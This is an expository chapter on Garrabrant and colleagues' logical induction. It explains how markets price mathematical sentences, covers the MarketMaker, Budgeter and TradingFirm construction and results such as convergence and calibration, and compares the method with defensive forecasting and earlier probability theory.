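In defensive forecasting, Forecaster faces one continuous betting strategy at a time, and every bet settles before the next round. Bets on mathematical statements can take much longer to settle. Someone who buys a ticket on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, may not live to see it proved or refuted. Some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore had to define what a bettor's tickets are worth while a question is still open. They also wanted a single set of prices that withstands every efficient bettor at once.

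### Prices and plausible worlds

A market is a program that gives, for each day n, a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ of a formal language. Traders buy and sell shares in φ at the day's price, and a share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A price can therefore express partial confidence in φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a program that acts only on what it can prove within a fixed budget makes a binary distinction, because it either finds a proof or doesn't.

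The prices record only what a reasoner believes so far. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, where the reasoner fills in a new column each day.

New theorems come from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3, ..., each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the natural numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

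A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and follows the usual rules for words such as "and", "or" and "not". This condition is much weaker than full consistency. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and let ψ be the same sentence with 3 in place of 7. Until the deductive process produces theorems that rule this out, some plausible worlds make both φ and ψ true. No plausible world makes both φ and "not φ" true, on any day. A computer can check the weaker condition for any finite list of sentences, but no program can decide in general whether such a list is consistent with arithmetic.

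### What a trader may do

A trader has a strategy for each day n, which lists finitely many sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares to buy in each. A negative number means a sale. The formulas may use any prices up to and including day n's. They may combine these prices with rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and the operation 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. Since all these operations are continuous, a small change in prices makes only a small change in the number of shares traded.

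A trader is efficiently computable if some program writes its formulas for day n in time polynomial in n. This time limit doesn't cover calculating the prices that go into the formulas, which may take the market far longer.

One trader in the paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which means the same thing. It buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells an equal number of shares of the more expensive one, and that number equals the difference in price. At prices of 0.4 and 0.6, it buys 0.2 shares of φ for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ" for 12 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so it keeps the 4 cents. This trader can correct a fault in the prices without using any information about whether φ is true or what φ is about.

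Most orders do depend on what turns out to be true. Suppose a trader places this order:

| Sentence | Price | Shares bought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | $0.90 | 4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | $0.05 | -3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | -1 |

The trader pays $3.60 for the first sentence and receives $1.13 for the other two, so the order costs $2.47. If no theorem has yet settled any of the three sentences, the trader's holdings minus this cost have four possible values.

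| 1 + 1 = 2 | Goldbach's conjecture | Net worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | +$0.53 |
| True | False | +$1.53 |
| False | True | -$6.47 |
| False | False | -$5.47 |

These are the trader's plausible net worths. Once the deductive process proves that 1 + 1 = 2, the last two rows disappear and only gains remain, even though Goldbach's conjecture is still open.

### The criterion

A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days n and all worlds plausible on day n. The lower bound limits how much the trader can lose, as the floor at zero does for Skeptic, but the trader may choose any fixed limit.

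Suppose that a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process outputs the sentence on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 by the end of day 9, and its plausible net worth ranges from -$4.50 to +$4.50. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each share is worth $1. The trader's net worth is $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because it never risked more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit.

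If the same trader bought shares in a sentence that nobody ever proves or refutes, its plausible net worth after 1,000 days would range from -$500 to +$500. The trader wouldn't be exploiting the market, because its possible losses grow without limit along with its possible gains.

A trader can fail the test even if it makes money on every completed deal. Suppose it buys 10 shares when the price is low and sells them when the price is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. It risks more and more before each profit, without limit, like a gambler who doubles his stake after each loss. A trader that never holds more than one share keeps its risk bounded. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, this trader could buy low and sell high, gain at least 20 cents on each cycle, and so exploit the market.

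A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor over the given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges, because otherwise the careful trader's strategy, smoothed to make it continuous, would exploit the market. The main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

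The online note *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the restriction to polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and states that a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders contains one for exponential-time traders. The contained inductor consists of the original's prices on a series of days with rapidly growing gaps between them. If the nth of these days is day 2^n, for example, a time limit polynomial in the day number is exponential in n.

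### Profits on questions that nobody settles

Exploitation doesn't require any share to pay out. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, as when φ is a sentence that the axioms can't settle and ψ is its negation. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process contains "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices don't change, it can keep repeating the purchase and exploit the market.

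In this example the trader gains in every plausible world, but a trader also exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited and its possible losses are bounded. Suppose φ has no proof, yet its price rises towards 1. A trader can sell one share when the price passes 1/2, another when it passes 3/4, another at 7/8 and so on. If φ is true, the trader loses at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to $1. Because φ has no proof, there is always a plausible world in which it is false, and each sale earns at least 50 cents there. A continuous version of this trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor the price of an unprovable sentence can't approach 1. The price of a sentence that can't be disproved can't approach 0, by the same argument with purchases instead of sales.

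### Prices that defeat one known trader

The algorithm has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. MarketMaker receives a single trader's formulas for the day and chooses prices at which the resulting order can earn almost nothing, as Forecaster does in the one-price theorem of defensive forecasting. Unlike in that theorem, one order may involve many sentences, and the demand for each may depend on the prices of the others.

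Let V(φ) be a proposed price for φ, and let T(φ) be the number of shares the trader would buy if V were today's price list. MarketMaker's adjustment rule replaces V(φ) with

max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))).

The rule adds the number of shares the trader buys to each price, or subtracts the number it sells, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Adding shares to a price makes little economic sense, but the rule is continuous because the trader's formulas are, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged.

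At a fixed point the order can't gain in any world. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in the world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's gain from the day's order is the sum, over the sentences it trades, of

T(φ) × (W(φ) - V(φ)).

As the first section explained, a trader at a fixed point of such a rule buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0. If it buys φ, T(φ) is positive and the bracket is W(φ) - 1, which is never positive. If it sells φ, T(φ) is negative and the bracket is W(φ), which is never negative. So no term of the sum is positive, and the order makes no profit. The argument holds in every world, including inconsistent ones, so MarketMaker doesn't need information about which sentences are theorems.

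Suppose a trader trades whenever the prices of φ and "not φ" don't add up to 1. At prices a and b, it orders 1 - a - b shares of each. At 0.2 and 0.3 it orders half a share of each, and the rule moves the prices to 0.7 and 0.8. The trader then sells half a share of each, and the rule moves the prices back to 0.2 and 0.3. Applying the rule repeatedly would therefore alternate between these two pairs of prices forever. But any two prices that add up to 1 are a fixed point, because the trader orders nothing at those prices.

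### Finding the prices by search

The prices at a fixed point may be irrational numbers, which a computer can't write out in full. For example, a trader that orders 1 - 2p² shares of φ at price p stops trading only at 1/√2, or 0.7071... On day n, MarketMaker therefore accepts any list of fractions as prices if the day's order can gain at most 2^-n in any world. On day 10 this limit is 1/1,024 of a dollar, or about 0.1 cents. A price of 0.707 is close enough, because the trader would buy only about 0.0003 shares and could gain less than 0.01 cents.

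Such a list always exists. The order involves finitely many sentences, so only finitely many combinations of truth values affect its value. The largest gain among these combinations changes continuously with the prices. It is zero or less at a fixed point, so it stays below 2^-n for every list of prices close enough to that point, including some lists whose prices are all rational numbers.

MarketMaker finds suitable prices by brute force. It tries finite lists of rational prices one at a time, calculates the trader's order at those prices, and checks the trader's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences. It stops at the first list that keeps the gain within the allowed limit in every case. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is needed only to prove that the search ends, and the algorithm never has to identify a fixed point.

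Over all days, the trader can gain at most $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + … = $1. Its plausible net worth therefore has an upper bound, so it doesn't exploit the market.

### Keeping a trader within its budget

One market has to withstand infinitely many traders, so the algorithm merges them into a single trader and has MarketMaker set prices against it. If the merged trader simply added up everyone's orders, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's gains, and there is no general way to tell from a trader's program whether its losses have a limit.

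Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and limits the trader's losses to that budget. In each plausible world, the trader's available money is b plus its net worth so far in that world. If today's order would lose more than the available money in some plausible world, Budgeter scales down the whole order until the trader can afford it in all of them. If the trader's original orders would have lost b dollars or more in some plausible world on an earlier day, Budgeter sets all its later orders to zero.

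Suppose the budget is $5 and the trader has already bought 6 shares of φ at 50 cents. It has $8 available in worlds where φ is true and $2 where φ is false. Today it orders 8 more shares at 50 cents, which would lose $4 if φ is false. This is twice the $2 available, so Budgeter halves the order to 4 shares. The trader's worst plausible net worth is now -$5, so Budgeter blocks all its trades from tomorrow on.

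If a proof of φ had arrived that morning, Budgeter would have ignored the worlds in which φ is false. It would have allowed the full order of 8 shares, because the trader could not have lost money on it in any remaining world. MarketMaker uses no theorems, so the deductive process affects prices only through Budgeter. Each theorem removes some worlds, which can let traders that bet correctly place larger orders and so have more influence on later prices.

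A budgeted trader still satisfies the definition of a trader, because Budgeter's scaling factor uses only the permitted operations and so keeps the order continuous in today's prices. A trader whose losses always stay below the budget b trades exactly as before. So any trader that exploits the market still does so under some large enough budget.

### One firm that contains every trader

To merge the traders, TradingFirm first lists them by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs a pair's program for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy in that time, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, the pair places no order that day. The list therefore contains all efficiently computable traders and no others.

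The kth trader joins TradingFirm on day k. The budget each trader needs isn't known in advance, so TradingFirm includes a copy of the trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^-(k+b), then adds the scaled orders together to get its own order.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but a computer can still calculate it. Only n traders have joined by day n. For the kth trader, a program can calculate an amount of money C that the trader could not have lost by that day at any prices. Budgets above C don't restrict the trader's orders, so TradingFirm can treat all the copies with those budgets as a single copy with weight 2^-(k+C).

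The firm's losses are also limited. The copy of trader k with budget b can cost it at most b × 2^-(k+b) dollars, and over all traders and budgets these amounts add up to $2.

Now suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. It is trader k for some k, and it misses only the first k - 1 days, which changes its net worth by a finite amount. Some budget b is large enough never to restrict it. If this copy has gained X dollars in some plausible world, the firm's net worth in that world is at least

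2^-(k+b) × X - 2,

because all the other copies together can lose at most $2. As X grows without limit, so does the firm's net worth. Therefore, if any efficient trader exploits the market, TradingFirm does too.

The full algorithm plays TradingFirm against MarketMaker. Each day has three steps:

1. TradingFirm combines the first n traders' strategies, using Budgeter, the theorems in D_n and the prices from earlier days.
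2. MarketMaker searches for today's prices, at which the firm's order can gain at most 2^-n in any world.
3. The algorithm publishes these prices and adds them to the history for tomorrow.

MarketMaker holds the firm's total gain to $1, so the firm doesn't exploit the market. It follows that no efficiently computable trader does.

The two bounds together also limit what each trader can earn. Suppose a trader is tenth on the list, needs a budget of $5, and earns X dollars. Its copy has weight 2^-15, or 1/32,768, so X/32,768 - 2 can be at most 1, and X can be at most $98,304. The limit doubles with each place further down the list and with each extra dollar of budget. No efficient trader can exploit the market, but one with a long program may still make a great deal of money.

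### A sentence about its own price

Kurt Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences gives, for each day n, a sentence χ_n that is true exactly when its own market price on day n is under 50 cents. It is therefore worth $1 if that price is under 50 cents and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a trader could bet like the abrupt bettor in the first section, who buys one ticket when the price is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or above. No price would clear the market, because this trader would buy or sell at every price. The trader would also make at least 50 cents a day, because χ_n is true exactly when its price is below 0.5, like rain under the Oakes–Dawid adversary.

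The rules exclude this trader because its order jumps at 0.5. A permitted trader can approximate it, for example by buying one share below 0.49, selling one above 0.51, and ordering 100 × (0.5 - p) shares at prices p in between. The permitted trader doesn't trade at 0.5, so that price clears the market. If it were the only trader on day 10, MarketMaker could also choose any price within about 0.00002 of 0.5. At 0.49999, the trader would buy a thousandth of a share and gain about 0.05 cents.

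A steeper trader would force the price closer to 0.5. More generally, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any rational threshold p between 0 and 1, if χ_n is provably true exactly when P_n(χ_n) is below p, then P_n(χ_n) tends to p as n grows in any logical inductor.

If the price were below p by more than some fixed amount on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would all be true, and a trader could buy them for less than p each. By waiting for the deductive process to settle earlier purchases before making new ones, the trader could keep its risk bounded while its profits grew without limit. If the price were too high by a fixed amount on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and the trader could profit by selling them. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor in this way, so the price must converge to p, and it ends up so close that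 no efficient trader can tell which side of p it is on.

The theorem concerns the price of χ_n on day n itself. Once the deductive process later establishes what that price was, and hence whether χ_n is true, the sentence's price goes to 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you are confident that you will, you have a reason to doubt the claim, and if you are confident that you won't, you have a reason to believe it. Your probability should therefore end up near 80 per cent.

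### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and say that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They don't give a definite running time, because the running time depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker tries the prices. For example, if TradingFirm trades 20 sentences, there are about 10^40 possible lists of prices to two decimal places, and MarketMaker may have to check each list it tries against about a million ways the sentences could be true or false.

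A stricter time limit on the traders, such as n² steps, would make the algorithm faster but the prices less well informed. The paper leaves as an open problem a similar trade-off between the time a logical inductor spends on each day's prices and how many days the prices take to converge.

No program can compute, for every sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 - ε if φ is provable. With such a program, one could decide whether any φ is provable, which is impossible in general, by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the one computed for that margin, when the price is 1 - ε or less.

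If φ is provable, the first search eventually finds a proof, and the second finds nothing. If φ isn't provable, its price can't approach 1, by the argument about the trader who sells at 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, so the second search succeeds. Together, the searches would decide whether any given sentence is provable. No program can do this for a consistent theory that can describe computer programs, so there can be no such timetable.

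The limiting prices aren't computable either. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that several other natural proposals for assigning probabilities to arithmetic give probabilities that the language of arithmetic can't even define. Weakening those proposals in the most natural way makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

The limiting prices of a logical inductor also fail a condition that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, that a reasoner who eventually sees every instance of a general law should become certain of the law. No computable method with coherent limiting probabilities can satisfy this condition. A logical inductor learns to expect that any particular computation won't find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. But its price for the general claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1, because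 the axioms can't prove that claim.

The logical induction criterion concerns only the long run, so it permits bad prices on any finite number of days. A logical inductor would still satisfy it if we replaced its prices for the first million days with nonsense. A trader's orders on those days change its net worth by a finite amount, which can't turn bounded gains into unbounded ones. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day.

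The algorithm also can't direct its computing time towards a particular question, whereas a mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture would look for statements that might imply or refute it. It is hard to see why a given price moved, too. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs "is not very transparent", which leaves room for a more principled account. In the 2016 paper they suggest trying the method on a limited subject, with very fast traders and prices that are only approximately stable, but they do not test whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

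## How logical induction matches and departs from the earlier constructions

Each main step of the logical induction algorithm resembles part of an earlier construction. The constructions differ mainly in who may bet, how much a bettor can lose, and what the prices guarantee.

| Construction | Who sets prices and outcomes | Bets | Permitted bettors | Limit on losses | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
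| Ville | A fixed measure; a sequence of 0s and 1s | On the next term | Any countable family of martingales | Starting capital | On almost every sequence, no gambler in the family gets infinitely rich |
| Computable betting | A fixed measure; a sequence of 0s and 1s | On the next term | Computable or lower semicomputable gamblers | Starting capital | On a random sequence, no permitted gambler gets infinitely rich |
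| Shafer and Vovk | Forecaster; Reality | On today's outcome | Any Skeptic | Starting capital | Skeptic has a strategy that makes him infinitely rich if a law such as the strong law fails |
| Foster and Vohra | Forecaster, partly at random; Reality, before the draw | None, only a calibration test | Bins or countably many checking rules | No money at stake | The expected calibration error becomes as small as one likes |
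| Defensive forecasting | Forecaster, who knows Skeptic's stake at every price; Reality | On today's outcome | Continuous strategies | None needed | Skeptic's capital never rises |
| Logical induction | The market; the deductive process | On many sentences, some of which never settle | Continuous strategies that a program writes in polynomial time | Any fixed sum, different for each trader | No permitted trader has limited losses and unlimited possible gains |

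Defensive forecasting is the closest match. For a market with a single sentence, the match is almost exact.

### A market with one sentence

Suppose that today's order involves only the sentence φ, and that the trader buys T(p) shares at price p, where T is continuous. In the 2005 game of Vovk and colleagues, Skeptic likewise commits himself to a continuous function before Forecaster names a price. If y is 1 when φ is true and 0 when it is false, the bettor's gain in both games is

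T(p)(y - p).

MarketMaker looks for a price that satisfies p = max(0, min(1, p + T(p))), where T(p) is the trader's order at price p. This holds only if T(p) is zero, or p is 1 and the trader buys, or p is 0 and the trader sells. The proof of the defensive forecasting theorem has the same three cases. So when the market prices only one sentence, the theorem that such a price exists is the same as the defensive forecasting theorem, and the intermediate value theorem is enough to prove both.

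The procedures still differ slightly in when they choose 0 or 1. Forecaster does so only if Skeptic's stake is never zero, while MarketMaker may do so even when the trader's order is zero at some other price. For example, a trader who orders p - 0.5 shares at price p creates fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. Forecaster would pick 0.5 and MarketMaker could pick any of the three, but the trader can't gain at any of them.

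MarketMaker's prices are also approximate, so a trader's total gain can approach $1, whereas Skeptic's capital never rises. In practice, defensive forecasters approximate too, as the program in the 2005 trial did.

The match extends to markets with many sentences. In the linear protocols of Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, a forecast is safe if moving from it along the vector of Skeptic's stakes, and then to the nearest permitted point, leads back to the same forecast. For a market, the permitted points can form a cube with one axis for each sentence, whose corners are the possible truth assignments.

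If a move ends outside the cube, the nearest point inside is found by replacing every coordinate above 1 with 1 and every coordinate below 0 with 0. For example, an order for 0.5 and -0.3 shares moves prices of 0.7 and 0.2 to 1.2 and -0.1, which are then replaced by 1 and 0. MarketMaker adjusts prices by the same rule. Both proofs then apply a fixed-point theorem of Brouwer's type.

Some corners of the cube are logically impossible, such as the one where φ and "not φ" are both true. MarketMaker protects against these corners too, just as Forecaster protects himself against every outcome Reality could choose. Logic enters through the other parts of the algorithm, which is where the two theories begin to differ.

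### Bets that stay open

In the forecasting game, every round ends with an outcome, so Skeptic's capital is always a single number. In logical induction, a trader's net worth is a range of values because it can differ between plausible worlds.

Suppose a trader buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells one share of ψ at 70 cents. It has spent 50 cents overall, and its net worth has four possible values.

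| φ | ψ | Net worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | +$1.50 |
| True | False | +$2.50 |
| False | True | -$1.50 |
| False | False | -$0.50 |

If the deductive process then proves that φ implies ψ, the second row disappears. The trader's best possible result falls by a dollar, although neither sentence has been decided and the trader has made no new trades. Skeptic's capital can't change this way, because it depends only on prices, stakes and outcomes.

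Both theories limit losses in a similar way. Shafer and Vovk require Skeptic to avoid debt whatever Reality does next, and logical induction requires a trader's losses to stay limited in every plausible world. But when Skeptic bets on tomorrow's weather, rain and dry weather are both possible, whereas many of logical induction's plausible worlds contain contradictions that the deductive process hasn't found yet. So a trader may have to limit a sound bet because of its losses in an impossible world.

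Open bets also change what a large profit means. In the testing game, a capital of 1,000 is strong evidence against the forecasts, by Ville's inequality. Truths of arithmetic don't follow a probability distribution, so a trader's profit of $1,000 can't be interpreted this way. Under the logical induction criterion, only unlimited gains count against the market.

### Risk limits that nobody knows in advance

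When Skeptic divides his money among many accounts, no account can lose more than its starting share, so he knows the limit on his total loss.

A trader in logical induction must have a limit on its losses, but the limit can be any size. If trader k can lose 4^k dollars, it can still lose 2^k dollars when given a weight of 2^-k, so the mixture's total possible loss is infinite. Smaller weights don't solve the problem, because another list of traders could have losses large enough to make the total infinite again.

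If the limit on each trader's losses were known, a plain mixture of traders would be enough. A trader that exploits the market and never loses more than $5 would still exploit it after dividing all its orders by 5, and would then never lose more than $1. One could rescale every trader this way and give trader k a weight of 2^-k. But no general method can find the limit from a trader's program, so the algorithm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget.

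Trimming solves a similar problem in the theory of random sequences, where some of the listed programs break the limit on probability. It ignores any string that would break the limit. Budgeter's task is harder because it must check every plausible world and keep each order continuous in today's prices, so it scales an order down gradually.

### Prices that change before the answer arrives

The forecaster in the basic game prices each day's rain once, whereas a logical inductor prices the same sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, every day. Traders can therefore profit from changes in the sentence's price even if nobody ever settles it, which is why the price of every sentence converges. Defensive forecasts of rain need not converge, because each one concerns a different event.

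Vovk's game with evolving probabilities comes closer to logical induction, since Skeptic can buy tickets one day and sell them at the next day's prices, and so profit from a forecaster who predictably raises his forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues' preemptive learning theorem rules out a similar fault in logical inductors.

Suppose a program efficiently writes down one new sentence φ_n for each day n. Let P_m(φ_n) be the price of φ_n on day m, and let H_n be the least upper bound of that price from day n onwards. The theorem is that

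lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf H_n,

where "lim inf" means the lowest level that a series of numbers keeps coming back to, or close to, forever. If every φ_n eventually reaches a price of 0.6, the prices on the sentences' own days can't keep returning to 0.5. Traders would buy at 0.5 and sell at 0.6, so the market must learn to charge about 0.6 from the start.

A logical inductor's probabilities on a given day need not be consistent with one another, as they must be in Vovk's game. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that on day 17 prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ alone at 0.01. The usual formula would make the conditional probability of φ given ψ equal to 12, so their definition caps it at 1.

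Conditioning still works in the long run. "Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor's conditional prices given a sentence ψ form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. Only the limiting prices have to obey all the laws of probability.

### Why the market can be computable

Nobody can compute a neutral measure, because a gambler could use the measure's own program against it. A similar attack on logical induction uses the sentence χ_n, which is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

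A trader whose order changes gradually with the price can't exploit this sentence. But a trader with enough time to run the market's program could find today's price before writing its order. It could then write "buy one share" if the price would be below 50 cents, and "sell one share" otherwise. Each order is for one share whatever the price, so it counts as continuous. The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, it would exploit the market at limited risk.

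Logical induction therefore needs the time limit on traders as well as continuity. A logical inductor withstands its traders because computing its prices takes more time than they have. So no logical inductor for a theory that can describe computer programs can compute its prices in polynomial time. For the same reason, a market that had to withstand every computable trader could not be computable.

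The computable sequence that defeats every gambler limited to n² steps depends on the same difference in speed, since a gambler with n^10 steps can predict it. In logical induction, the forecaster is slower than the bettors. The market's other advantage over a neutral measure is that its prices are approximate, cover only finitely many sentences each day, and can be corrected later, whereas a neutral measure must fix the probabilities of all strings at once.

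### Calibration when answers come late

To test a logical inductor's calibration, take an efficiently computable list of sentences φ_1, φ_2 and so on, each of which the theory can prove or refute. Let t_i be 1 if φ_i is provable and 0 if not. Give sentence i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and let the weights add up to infinity. The average bias after n days is

B_n = (w_1(P_1(φ_1) - t_1) + ... + w_n(P_n(φ_n) - t_n))/(w_1 + ... + w_n).

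The weights may depend continuously on current and past prices. To check forecasts near 80 per cent, one can give full weight to prices well inside a narrow range around 0.8 and reduce the weight steadily to zero towards the edges. Foster and Hart's smooth calibration also uses such weights. Sharp bins would make the test impossible to pass, because the prices of the sentences χ_n approach 0.5, yet every χ_n priced below 0.5 is true and the rest are false.

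Checking calibration only within bins of forecasts with similar probabilities is a weak test. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner whose 80 per cent forecasts have come true too rarely can repair its record by assigning 80 per cent to some statements it knows are true. Foster and Hart's "backcasting" forecaster balances its record in a similar way. The logical induction theorems therefore allow forecasts to be weighted in any way a trader could calculate, which also covers biases that depend on the type of sentence.

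The theorem on recurring unbiasedness is weaker than the earlier calibration theorems. Foster and Vohra's forecaster keeps the expected error small from some day on, and a smoothly calibrated forecaster has, for every T, a definite bound on its error after T days. For a logical inductor, zero is only a limit point of B_n, so B_n comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If B_n converges, it converges to zero, but it may instead swing back and forth forever.

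Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of such swings. They arrange sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster make the same claim, that a certain digit of π is even, and the digit is too far out for anyone to compute in time. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the right price for every sentence is about 0.5.

The first four clusters contain 1,111 sentences, 1,000 of them in the fourth. At least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are therefore true if the fourth cluster's digit is even, and at most 10 per cent are if it is odd. If every price is 0.5, the average bias is at least 0.4 in size either way. The next cluster may push the bias just as far in the other direction, in which case B_n passes close to zero in between.

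Suppose the same 1,111 outcomes were days of rain, announced one at a time. A forecaster would notice a long run of rain starting and raise the forecasts. With 11 bins, the smooth procedure in the Foster–Vohra section guarantees an average error of at most √(11 × 1,111)/1,111, or about 0.10, whatever the outcomes. A logical inductor cannot make this correction because it learns the answer for a cluster long after it has priced the whole cluster.

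A second theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, guarantees that B_n approaches zero if the weights select only sentences spaced so far apart that a program can decide each one before the next comes up. When sentences take long to decide, this covers few predictions. If deciding φ_n takes 2^n steps, for example, the days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 are far enough apart, but the next day on this list is 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. The guarantee then covers four predictions in the first million days. Starting on another day gives another, equally sparse list, and the theorem doesn't combine these lists into a guarantee about all days together.

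Shorter delays don't make forecasting logical sentences more like forecasting the weather. If a program can decide φ_n in polynomial time, a trader can run it on day n and bet on the answer, so the price must approach the truth and there is little left to calibrate. Delay therefore matters only for sentences that take longer than any polynomial to decide. Nobody can calculate in advance whether it will rain, yet everyone knows the next day. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a version of logical induction that receives a new random bit every day, which would be closer to weather forecasting, but they leave it for other work.

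### Pseudorandom sentences and Ville's objection

The digits of π are fixed, but a reasoner who can't compute a distant digit has to treat it much like a random one. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted frequency of true sentences approaches p under every weighting in a given set. Their main theorem uses the set of all weightings whose weights sum to infinity and which an efficient program can write as continuous functions of the market's prices.

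This is very close to von Mises's definition of a collective. A weighting of 0s and 1s picks out some of the terms, as a place selection does, and other weightings give terms partial weight. Since each weighting comes from a program, the set of weightings is countable, as Wald required.

The theorem is that if a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p in this sense, the price of φ_n on day n approaches p. Suppose one in ten of the chosen digits of π is a 7, but the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 7 cents. A trader buys one share, waits for the answer, and then buys another. A thousand purchases cost $70 and about 100 pay $1, for a profit of about $30. The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, so its risk is limited.

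This argument works only if one in ten of the shares the trader buys pays out. The definition of pseudorandomness ensures this, because the days on which the trader buys are one of the permitted weightings. The proof thus uses von Mises's principle of the excluded gambling system to show that the trader can't accidentally select digits that are rarely 7s. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense.

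If every sentence in the list is a theorem, the frequency is 1 under every weighting, so the price of φ_n on day n approaches 1. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though there is no proof that it always does. Running the program on any particular input proves that the output for that input is one of these three numbers. A logical inductor's price on day n for this claim about the nth input therefore approaches 1, even if the program would take far longer to run. The forecasting games have no similar theorem, because every outcome in them arrives at the end of its round.

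Ville's objection applies to the definition of pseudorandomness, which tests only frequencies. To see how a sequence can pass these tests and still favour one side, suppose as an idealization that sentence n is true with probability

1/2 + 1/(2n^(1/4)),

independently of the others. This probability is 0.55 on day 10,000 and 0.505 on day 100 million. The advantage vanishes, so with probability one the frequency of true sentences approaches 1/2 under every weighting in the set. But after 10,000 days there are about 1,333 more true sentences than false ones, while for a fair coin a difference of about 100 would be typical. With immediate settlement, a gambler who kept buying at 50 cents would gain without limit.

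The objection does not affect the theorem. Pseudorandomness is only an assumption there, and the conclusion that the price approaches 1/2 is correct for this sequence. A looser definition makes the theorem more useful because it covers more sequences. Garrabrant and colleagues loosen theirs further by considering only weightings that put a limited total weight on the days between n and some much later day f(n). The sequence of clusters then also counts as pseudorandom, and they can show that its prices approach 1/2 despite the swings in its record.

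Like Ville's, the logical induction criterion rejects prices that let a bettor make unlimited gains. But delayed settlement weakens this test. If a bet made on day n settles only on day 2^n, a trader that holds one share at a time can bet on days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. In the example, its expected gains at a price of 50 cents are about 42, 35, 25 and 3 cents, and all later gains add far less than a cent. Its total expected profit is about $1.06, however long it plays. This trader therefore could not exploit a market that always charged exactly 50 cents, although Ville's gambler would become infinitely rich on the same sequence if bets settled daily.

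### Sequences that no theorem mentions

A logical inductor can also make predictions about things that logic alone doesn't determine. We can add new symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on to the language, each standing for a statement that the axioms never mention. A string of 0s and 1s then becomes a sentence. For example, 101 stands for "b_1 is true, b_2 is false and b_3 is true". No theorem rules out any such string, so every infinite sequence remains possible.

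Let P(x) be the limiting price of the sentence for a string x, and let M be the universal semimeasure. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 with

P(x) ≥ C × M(x)

for every x. In terms of betting, this means that the universal gambler, who bets according to M, can never multiply his money by more than 1/C at the limiting prices of a logical inductor.

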